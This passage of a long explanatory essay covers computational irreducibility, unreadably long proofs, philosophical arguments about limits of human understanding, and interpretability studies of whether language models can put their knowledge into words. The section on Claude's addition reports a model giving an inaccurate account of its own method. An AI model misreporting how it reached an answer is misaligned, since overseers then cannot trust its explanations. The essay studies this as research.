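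Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the value of its left neighbour, but flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. Starting from a single 1 with nothing but 0s on either side, the first rows are:

| Row | Pascal's triangle | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 2 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
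| 3 | 1 3 3 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 4 6 4 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same addition but records only whether the sum is odd. So each of its rows is a row of Pascal's triangle with odd numbers replaced by 1 and even numbers by 0, plus an extra 0 between neighbours.

This gives Rule 90 a shortcut, because in 1878 the mathematician Édouard Lucas published a test for whether a number in Pascal's triangle is odd. You write the number's row and its place in that row in binary, counting both from 0. The number is odd if the row has a 1 everywhere the place has a 1, and even otherwise. Row 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. Place 40 is 0000101000, so the number there is odd, and place 3 is 0000000011, so the number there is even. To work out every row up to row 1,000, you would fill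 in about a million cells. With the test, you compare ten pairs of digits for row 1,000 and 30 for row one billion.

Nobody has found a test like this for Rule 30. The values down its middle column begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue to look like coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether 1s and 0s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th value always takes at least about *n* steps. The first billion values do not settle into a repeating pattern, and 500,025,038 of them are 1s. The column passed Wolfram's many statistical tests for randomness, and he tried and failed to train a neural network to predict it.

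Rule 30 differs by only one term from Rule 150, which mathematicians can analyze completely with ordinary algebra. In Rule 30, a cell's new value is 1 if *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is odd and 0 if it is even, where *p*, *q* and *r* are the current values of the left, middle and right cells. Rule 150 is the same without the *qr*.

### What mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians have proved much less about irreducibility than the examples suggest. In 1986 Erica Jen showed that no two columns of Rule 30 can both end up repeating, but her argument does not extend to a single column. Wolfram himself only "strongly suspects" that Rule 30 is irreducible.

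A long failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram gives the example of the powers of 3 written in base 6, one under another. A cellular automaton produces each row from the one above, and the pattern looks complicated. Yet finding 3ⁿ doesn't take *n* multiplications, because repeated squaring is faster. Starting from 3, ten squarings reach 3¹⁰²⁴. Until 1995, people also assumed that finding a given digit of π meant computing all the earlier ones. Then Simon Plouffe found a method that skips them, although it still takes at least about *n* steps to reach the *n*th digit.

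The firmest result is Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No program can tell in every case whether another program will ever stop, so no program can answer every question about Rule 110's eventual behavior. But this limit concerns behavior over unlimited time from some starting rows. Wolfram accepts that universality does not settle how long it takes to compute a particular result from a particular start.

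Stephen Wolfram says on the Wolfram Science website that he strongly suspects the vast majority of complex-looking behaviour in nature is irreducible. This is the claim that matters most outside mathematics, and it is a conjecture. The definition is also unsettled. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), the idea still lacked a robust formal definition, and there is some evidence that the same problem can count as irreducible or not depending on how someone represents it.

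### Simple laws for large scales

People rarely need to know everything about a process. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure and temperature of the air still follow a simple law. Physicists call this kind of simplification coarse-graining. It replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only large-scale features.

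The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 of Wolfram's rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe a procedure with a strict test:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a way to turn each block into one coarse cell, losing some information.
3. Look for a new rule for the coarse cells that always agrees with the old one. Running the old rule for *N* steps and then coarsening must give exactly the same row as coarsening first and running the new rule for one step.

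Rule 146, for example, makes patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three cells are 1. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Under Rule 146, a run of fifteen 1s shrinks to nine in three steps while a messy fringe grows on both sides. In the coarse version, the same change is five 1s shrinking to three in one step. Anyone can therefore work out that a solid run of 3,000 1s will be gone after 1,500 steps, without tracing the fringe.

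Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. A coarse version that groups the cells into blocks of two shows where the jams are but not where each car is.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including some that look as complicated as any. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or the variants made by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. They suspect they only lacked computing power, since automata became easier to simplify as the blocks grew in their experiments, but they could not prove this always happens.

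The figure of 240 makes the result look a bit better than it is, because it counts any simplification that passes the test, including useless ones. For example, Rule 110 can never produce a certain pattern of five cells. If the coarse cell is 1 only for that pattern, the coarse row is all 0s after one step, which is a correct but uninteresting prediction. Israeli and Goldenfeld's best case is a universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, with 14 possible values per cell. It has a coarse version in which every cell keeps its value, and this tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, Albert and Culik had left parts of the automaton's rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in with a convenient choice.

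So a process can be practically impossible to predict in detail and still follow laws simple enough to teach in a lesson. Whether those laws are useful depends on the question. A traffic planner may only need to know where the jams are, but the outcome of a chess game can depend on which of two adjacent squares a pawn occupies.

### The limit binds machines too

A trained network is also a computation, so it cannot skip steps that have no shortcut. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram tested this with a network of about 800,000 parameters. He used 32 million examples of how one cellular automaton develops in a strip 64 cells wide, training the network to continue each example from its first half. It got the simple regions right but was only roughly right in the complicated ones. Another network, trained to predict the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, did well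 on simple paths and worse on tangled ones. These were small networks, and Wolfram had not proved that either process is irreducible, so the experiments illustrate his view more than they support it.

Irreducibility limits machines as well as people, which undercuts the argument for unteachable knowledge. If a machine predicts an irreducible process better than anyone, it must have gone through the steps, so its advantage is speed and there is no insight to pass on. A child can learn Rule 30 in a few minutes and would then have the same method for finding the billionth row as any computer, even though working it out by hand would take far longer than a lifetime. If the machine needs much less work than the process itself, there is a shortcut after all, and it depends on a regularity that people might learn.

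Real systems often get their advantage over humans from both teachable knowledge and sheer computation, as AlphaZero does by combining a network's judgement with search.

A machine can also do the computing in advance and store the results, as an endgame database does. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 28,000 hours to take in a table of the first billion values in Rule 30's middle column. The table would not help them work out the next value.

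Like the program that generates the bishops table, a shortcut may be easy to explain but too slow for a person to use. Wolfram's direct method takes roughly a trillion cell updates to get the millionth value of the column. If someone found a way to do it in a million steps, mathematicians could teach it, but a student doing one step a second would still need more than 11 days. According to Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), neither people nor language models can run code in their heads.

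### Regularities that people might miss

The more serious objection is that a machine may find regularities that are real but too numerous or intricate for people to grasp. Wolfram expects some to be unfamiliar because human brains learn from sights and sounds, while a network can train directly on molecules or financial transactions. He thinks networks predict the shapes of proteins largely by matching pieces to proteins they have already seen, but probably also use regularities nobody knew about. If a few of these keep turning up, they amount to new scientific results. He thinks it quite likely, though not certain, that some picture would make such a regularity obvious to people. For instance, the pattern might be visible only throughout a three-dimensional volume, where people struggle even to tell fluffy clouds apart.

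Wolfram was more pessimistic five months later in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), which describes a toy version of training. Each cell in a grid follows either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the goal is a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program changes one cell's rule at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. It easily reaches 50, by a different route each time, but Wolfram could see no mechanism in most of its solutions, which just happen to work. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, so that the wall's pattern reflects the stones rather than a plan. He concludes that people can't expect a general explanation of how a trained system works, and that such systems would lose much of their power if they were forced to be understandable.

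Wolfram's own example suggests that explanations may still be within reach. He notes that a simple solution is easy to construct by putting Rule 146 in a single well-chosen place, but that the random search normally misses it. An inscrutable solution can therefore exist alongside a simple one that works equally well, as in the credit data, where a small decision tree matched an eight-layer network.

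Wolfram infers irreducibility mostly from how complicated the pictures look, but the powers of 3 look complicated too, and there is a shortcut for computing them. Most ordinary networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers, so finding out what a network will do takes only one quick run. Networks are hard to explain because they have so many parts. The worry about too many regularities is therefore a problem of description length, and irreducibility gives it little extra support. Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, but he doesn't know whether people will learn anything they care about from the pockets in trained networks.

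### Proofs that people can check but not follow

People can be sure that some mathematical results are true without understanding why. Many mathematicians think certainty without understanding misses the point of their work. William Thurston, quoted in Boston Review, said that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls the theorems and proofs that machines now produce only the residue of that work.

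One famous case involves no machine learning. Ronald Graham asked whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour that many numbers. Their program used symmetry and other tricks to reduce these to about a trillion cases, then showed that each one leads to a contradiction. A single step is easy to follow. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, because 9 + 16 = 25. The calculation took two days on 800 processor cores, and the full proof fills about 200 terabytes. At 25 characters a second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read it.

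A separate and much simpler program can check every step, so people have excellent grounds for believing the result, but they still don't know why the limit is 7,825. That number is the long side of several triples, including 625² + 7,800² = 7,825² and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825². If 625 and 7,800 are red and 5,180 and 5,865 are blue, then 7,825 can't be either colour. The proof establishes that every acceptable colouring of the smaller numbers rules out both colours for 7,825 in a similar way, but it gives no general reason. The program only searched, so it didn't find a general reason that people failed to understand.

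Nobody has shown that a short proof doesn't exist. The length of a proof also depends on the axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept without proof. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system of axioms can greatly shorten some proofs. For any function that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, such as 2 to the power of *L*, some theorem has a proof of length *L* in the stronger system, but its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than the function's value at *L*.

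Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument for a result of this kind in 1971. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take the usual axioms of arithmetic and a statement *A* that they can neither prove nor refute. Add *A* as a new axiom.
2. For any statement *B*, "*A* or *B*" now has a short proof, because *A* is an axiom.
3. Suppose that the old axioms never needed more than some computable length to prove the same thing. A program could then find out whether they prove "*A* or *B*" by trying every proof up to that length.
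4. But the old axioms prove "*A* or *B*" exactly when *B* follows from them together with "not *A*", and no program can decide that for every *B*. So there is no such length.

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos described a logical inference that has a short, readable proof if the proof can reason about sets of things as well as the things themselves. If it can reason only about the things themselves, the number of symbols in the shortest proof is greater than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below.

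A proof too long for anyone to read may shrink to a few pages with a new axiom or a richer way of reasoning. Readers would then have to decide whether to trust the addition, and no proof in the old system can settle that question.

In any system of axioms that people settle on, if it includes arithmetic, some fairly short theorems have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read. This is because no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any given statement has a proof. A machine might find and check one of these long proofs, and people could then learn that the theorem is true, but they could not follow a proof of it unless stronger axioms allowed a shorter one. Nobody knows how many of the questions that mathematicians care about are like this.

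## Are some ideas beyond human understanding in principle?

Given enough time, a person could follow a 200-terabyte proof, because each step is simple. Some philosophers think there may also be ideas that people could never grasp, even with unlimited time, because human minds cannot form the concepts involved. If a machine's knowledge used such concepts, it would be impossible to teach to people.

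### Minds with a fixed reach

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that every finite thinking system, including the human brain, has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his conclusion that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The linguist Noam Chomsky separates *problems*, which people have not solved but could, from *mysteries*, whose answers lie outside the human capacity to form theories. He regards the existence of such limits as a truism of biology. People are animals, and other animals have similar limits; pigs, for example, will never understand prime numbers.

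This makes limits plausible but doesn't show where they are. Fodor's inference also has a gap, because a fixed structure does not always mean a narrow range. A computer's circuits never change, yet it can run programs its designers never thought of.

In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel notes that someone who never develops beyond a mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. He then imagines a species in which everyone is like that. They have a language and know a good deal about the world. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right, although he could not give an example. Nagel thinks humans may be in the same position.

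The thought experiment counters the claim that it is meaningless to talk of truths people could never conceive. But it doesn't show that ordinary adults are like the nine-year-olds. Adults may have crossed a threshold beyond which writing and mathematics let them keep building new concepts out of old ones. Whether such a threshold exists is the main point in dispute.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

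The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show exactly where one limit lies. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. Imagine a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so the things that atoms explain would baffle it for ever, although there is nothing magical about atoms. McGinn believes that people are in this position with regard to consciousness:

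1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brains produce consciousness. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. Looking inward shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, so introspection cannot reveal P.
3. The senses show things laid out in space, and no spatial feature of a brain would make it intelligible that the brain is conscious. So looking at brains cannot reveal P either.
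4. Scientists can infer things that they cannot perceive, but they do so by extending what they do perceive, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. They also infer only what they need to explain their physical data, and consciousness is not among those data.
5. People have no other way of forming concepts of the brain or of consciousness.
6. So people are cognitively closed to P.

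Step 4 is the weakest. Quantum physicists describe particles with mathematical objects that are nothing like small versions of visible things. Researchers can also record what people say they are experiencing while measuring their brains, then look for a hypothesis that explains why the experiences and brain activity go together. McGinn would object that any such hypothesis must take its concepts from either experience or the study of the brain, and that neither kind can explain the connection. But that comes close to assuming his conclusion.

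Even if McGinn's argument works, it gives little support to the idea of superhuman knowledge that people cannot learn. His limit comes from the kind of concepts people form, so he expects that descendants with much larger brains would still be stumped. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, Fodor described this possibility as being "smart in the wrong way". A machine that learned about consciousness from human writings and brain scans might be stumped too. A chess network's knowledge, whatever form it takes, is about pieces and squares, which people can already think about.

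### Dennett's objection, and the help of tools

The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a 1991 review that McGinn set limits to human thought without looking at the concepts that scientists of the mind were already using. In 2017 he added that anyone who poses a question they claim is unanswerable opens an investigation that might prove them wrong.

Being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. McGinn's copying mind could wonder why water boils and never find out. Dennett's point is more damaging to someone who explains *why* an answer is out of reach. Boudry and colleagues point out that, to give such an explanation, McGinn would need to know about consciousness, the human mind and the mismatch between them, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can understand consciousness.

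Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two failures: being unable to produce a true theory of something, and having the theory but never finding that it makes intuitive sense. McGinn's evidence is mostly that he finds the mind–body problem bewildering, which shows at most the second failure.

A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the difference. Nobody can picture one as they picture a cube, but its parts are easy to count. Dragging a square in a new direction makes a cube. There are two copies of the square, one at each end, while every corner traces out a new edge and every edge traces out a new face. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract, and the same rules apply:

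| | Square | Cube | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Edges | 4 | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 | 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 |
| Flat faces | 1 | 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 | 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 |

Someone who learns these rules can work out the five-dimensional case without help, so the knowledge meets the standard for transmission even though they never learn to picture higher dimensions.

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish what a bare brain can do from what people can do with writing, mathematics, instruments and each other. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that human brains, adapted to slow objects and weak gravity, will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time well. Boudry and colleagues suspect that any limit will feel like a swamp, where each advance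 takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall. They want those who believe some mysteries are permanently beyond us to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

That is a demanding requirement, because nobody can survey every tool that people might invent. Tools also make it harder to judge whether knowledge has been transmitted, because when a tool does more of the work, its success is weaker evidence that the person understands.

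### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects any limit in principle on human understanding. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he claims that people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. He relies on the mathematician Alan Turing's finding that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. In an interview with the podcaster Naval Ravikant, Deutsch said that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but none that could compute something ours cannot.

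*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the central passage of the book, in which Deutsch considers two ways people might fall short of another intelligence. If they lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, a claim Deutsch considers as arbitrary as belief in the supernatural.

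The second half of this argument is missing a step, because an explanation can exist without being available to everyone. Relativity would be beyond Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds, but that would not make gravity supernatural. Deutsch also needs the claim that any mind that can explain things at all can explain everything. He is less sure of that, granting that there could conceivably be several levels of universality and only tentatively assuming that there are not.

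### Carrying out the steps without understanding them

The first half depends on what a person gains by running a program. One commenter in that discussion said that with an endless notebook he could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Three rules define the function for whole numbers *m* and *n* from 0 upwards:

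- *A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- *A*(*m*, 0) = *A*(*m* − 1, 1)
- *A*(*m*, *n*) = *A*(*m* − 1, *A*(*m*, *n* − 1))

Someone who blindly applies these rules to *A*(2, 3) gets 9 after using them 44 times. For *A*(2, 1000), they would need about two million steps. Someone who notices that *A*(2, *n*) always equals 2*n* + 3 can say at once that *A*(2, 1000) is 2,003. Both people get the right answer, but only the second understands this part of the function.

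The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. His replies are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Doing a neural network's arithmetic by hand would give a person no more understanding than that. It would also take over 300,000 years to use every weight of a trillion-weight network once, at ten seconds per multiplication.

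According to *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on the book, Deutsch's rule is "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." Under this rule, being able to program something is necessary for understanding it but not sufficient, so Deutsch doesn't equate running a program with understanding it.

A better universalist reply is that understanding is itself a computation. Grasping an idea is a physical process, so a computer can reproduce it, and people can run that computation too. A commenter called alanf argues that if people learn to write programs with general intelligence, memory and processing speed won't limit human understanding.

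But if the computation runs on paper or on a computer, the whole system may understand the idea while the person operating it does not. Another commenter wrote that he could build a perfect simulation of a human being and still not understand it. A universalist can say that the person and the computer together understand the idea. But on that view, anyone with a chess program on a laptop already understands superhuman chess, even though nobody has taught them anything.

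The argument from universality is much stronger if the computation runs in the person's own head, because the person then understands. But the brain must be able to run the program and have room for it, and the person has to acquire it at the speed people learn, since nobody can wipe a brain and load new software. If the brain is flexible enough, no kind of knowledge is out of reach, but a great deal of knowledge may still be too large for a person to learn. Universality therefore leaves open whether the knowledge has a short enough description.

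People might one day enlarge their brains with added hardware, but this would create a different learner rather than teach the original one. One commenter thought that such an enlargement would let his future self understand anything, but that his future self still couldn't come back and explain it to him. His example was group theory, a branch of algebra. As a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it.

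### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible machines

Besides his argument from compression, Yampolskiy gives several other arguments that no human could completely understand an accurate explanation of some of an advanced AI's decisions.

One argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding is an analogy with intelligence tests. Universities demand higher scores for harder subjects, so some concepts may need an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever scored. But IQ only ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, so about one person in 10²³ would reach it. Scores that high don't measure anything. The analogy also gives no independent way to tell how much intelligence a concept requires.

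He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot match every state of a larger mind. That is true, but it sets far too high a standard for understanding, since a plumber can understand plumbing well without tracking every molecule in a pipe.

A third argument compares people and advanced AI to different classes of abstract machine. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one, because it can't keep count if the brackets nest deeply enough. A machine that can keep adding to its memory can do this at any depth. Yampolskiy concedes that people would belong to the same class as the AI if they had infinite time, so the argument concerns practical limits rather than limits in principle.

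His last argument uses Gödel's theorem. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some correct decisions have no explanation, because some true statements have no proof. He admits that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning. The theorem also limits machines that use the same axioms, so it does not cover the case where a machine has a proof that people can't follow.

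### What each side would accept as a counterexample

McGinn would have to concede if someone found a theory that made the link between brain and consciousness as unremarkable as the link between the liver and bile. Vlerick and Boudry would count an accurate theory as a success even if nobody ever found it intuitive, so an unintuitive theory could satisfy them but not McGinn.

The general claims are harder to refute. Fodor, Chomsky and Nagel say only that some thoughts are or may be beyond human understanding, so mastering a new idea shows only that this idea is not one of them. Yampolskiy's claim is about "certain decisions", so a good explanation of one decision would not refute it.

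A counterexample to Deutsch's view would be an idea that some other mind understands but people never could, whatever tools they used. People could have indirect evidence of such an idea, just as Nagel's nine-year-olds could find their way with a satellite navigation device that relies on relativity. But however long people failed to understand the idea, Deutsch could say that they had not found the right explanation yet. Only a proof that no explanation would ever work could rule out that possibility.

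Claims about a particular skill and a stated amount of study are much easier to test than claims that an idea is beyond human understanding in principle. For example, one player who mastered a certain chess ending within 1,000 hours of study would refute the claim that nobody can.

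## Can an AI system put what it knows into words?

AlphaZero can't explain its skill in words, but language models will explain almost anything on request. Such an explanation passes on what the model knows only if four conditions hold. Whatever produces the explanation must have access to the knowledge the model uses to perform the task. The model must have words for that knowledge. Its training must reward true reports, not just convincing ones. The listener must be able to understand the report.

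### An addition that Claude explains wrongly

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by the company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name, and followed which features drove which. Two calculations ran side by side:

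- One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other worked out only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to what amounts to an entry in a memorised table, and from there to "the sum ends in 5".

Claude answered 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the same features active as before.

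The researchers think Claude learned to do sums and to explain them separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, while it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, so nothing forced its explanations to match its method. The shoppers who chose stockings by position made a similar mistake when they gave the reasons anyone would expect.

Claude also uses the table entry in text that doesn't mention addition. In a list of references, the same feature became active when Claude was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This test matters because they made the change in the real network, which the copy only approximates.

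Tracing gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were the successes. The addition example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often it does.

### Can a model notice its own states?

A model's true description of itself isn't enough to show that it has access to its internal states. It may correctly call itself a neural network only because it learned to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets three conditions besides accuracy. The report must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own earlier answers. It must also recognize that it is in the state, rather than just act on it. If researchers stimulate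 a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the completion only reflects that tendency and doesn't meet the third condition.

To test this, Lindsey planted ideas in the models. He recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity in a new conversation. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the idea.

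Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, did this about 20% of the time, even with the injection at the right place and strength. Naming the idea is the important part, because a model could guess whether one was injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar test, the prompt tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought, so a model that always said yes would be right half the time.

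In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added the idea of bread to the model's activity from just before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. It was apparently checking what it had been about to say, although he had not asked it to examine its internal activity.

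Models have some access to their own states, but it is unreliable, and Lindsey could not directly show that they recognize a state as a state. He tested models from 2025, and later ones may do better. Even a model that scored 100% would have shown only that it can name a single idea the researcher already had a word for, and explaining a skill requires much more.

### How much can reach the words?

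In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, tried to measure which parts of its own activity a model can talk about. They calculated, on average over 1,000 texts, how a small change in the activity at each layer affects the model's chance of producing each word, now or later. This gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the activity. Reading the activity along these directions produces a list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

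The list often contains steps that the model doesn't state. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" was on its list before it answered 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Similar swaps on 50 such questions produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

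At any moment, about 25 of these word directions were meaningfully active, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. To test whether this small part carries what the model can report, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for various ideas into a part made of word directions, which held about 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped one of the two parts for the matching part of a different idea. The new idea appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the word part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

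Variation in activity doesn't measure knowledge, and the features outside the word part mostly track things like grammar, so it doesn't follow that a model can't say 90% of what it knows. An experiment on line breaks also shows that a model can sometimes use information without putting it into words, then report it when asked. A model continuing a text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared on its word list, and altering the number directions did not change where it broke the line. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared on the list and it answered 46. The same alteration then changed its answer to 65.

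Other abilities didn't depend on the list. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on its list. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Whatever produces Spanish grammar doesn't use the word. They also blocked the ten strongest word directions throughout the middle of the network. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that needed an unspoken step. On maths problems, the damage was much smaller when the model could write out the steps.

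Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their questions led to some changes in the work before publication. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication. A more important limit for the question of superhuman knowledge is that the method finds ideas through the words in the model's vocabulary, mostly one word or word fragment at a time, so it is bound to miss an idea that has no word.

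### Ideas without words

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human ideas and machine ideas as two overlapping circles, with some ideas shared and others held only by humans or only by machines. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) place whatever lay behind AlphaGo's move 37 among the machine-only ideas. They suspect that even the shared ideas differ between humans and machines on close inspection.

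AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so it gives some evidence about how much an AI system's concepts overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a weighted sum of the network's activity could predict well-known chess ideas, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. For many ideas it could, and the predictions improved during training. For a few, including the Stockfish program's formula for threats, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have found something better than the formula, or it may have kept the same information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

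Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine ideas, just as Dutch speakers have *gezelligheid* for a cosy, sociable warmth that English speakers need a phrase to describe. They accept that a longer description may always be able to stand in for a missing word, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. They make a sensible case for new words, but concede that a missing word doesn't make an idea impossible to state. A new word turns a long definition into one chunk, as "Mersenne prime" does for a reader of mathematics.

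A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues use the word in requests and adjust its list of numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the model's answers resemble a set of chosen examples. In one test, the word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, a small model called Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Its guesses became much more varied when the request included the new word.

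That word carried a human idea to the machine. Hewitt and colleagues also tried the other direction, training a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma produced ones that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asked for the opposite, it produced ones that it rated 3.2, and in one example it refused to help with a tiramisu recipe. People can learn a little about Gemma's preferences from this, but the gap is small, and the idea that a model rates refusals poorly is hardly new.

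### Asking a model what its new word means

A later study tested whether a model can explain a word that it has learned only from examples. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained Gemma on seven new words, then asked it for synonyms and had it fill in a questionnaire about what each word meant. Another model turned the questionnaire answers into a description. To check the results, they took the new word out of the request, put the synonym or description in its place, and measured how far Gemma's answers moved from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

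| What the examples had in common | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

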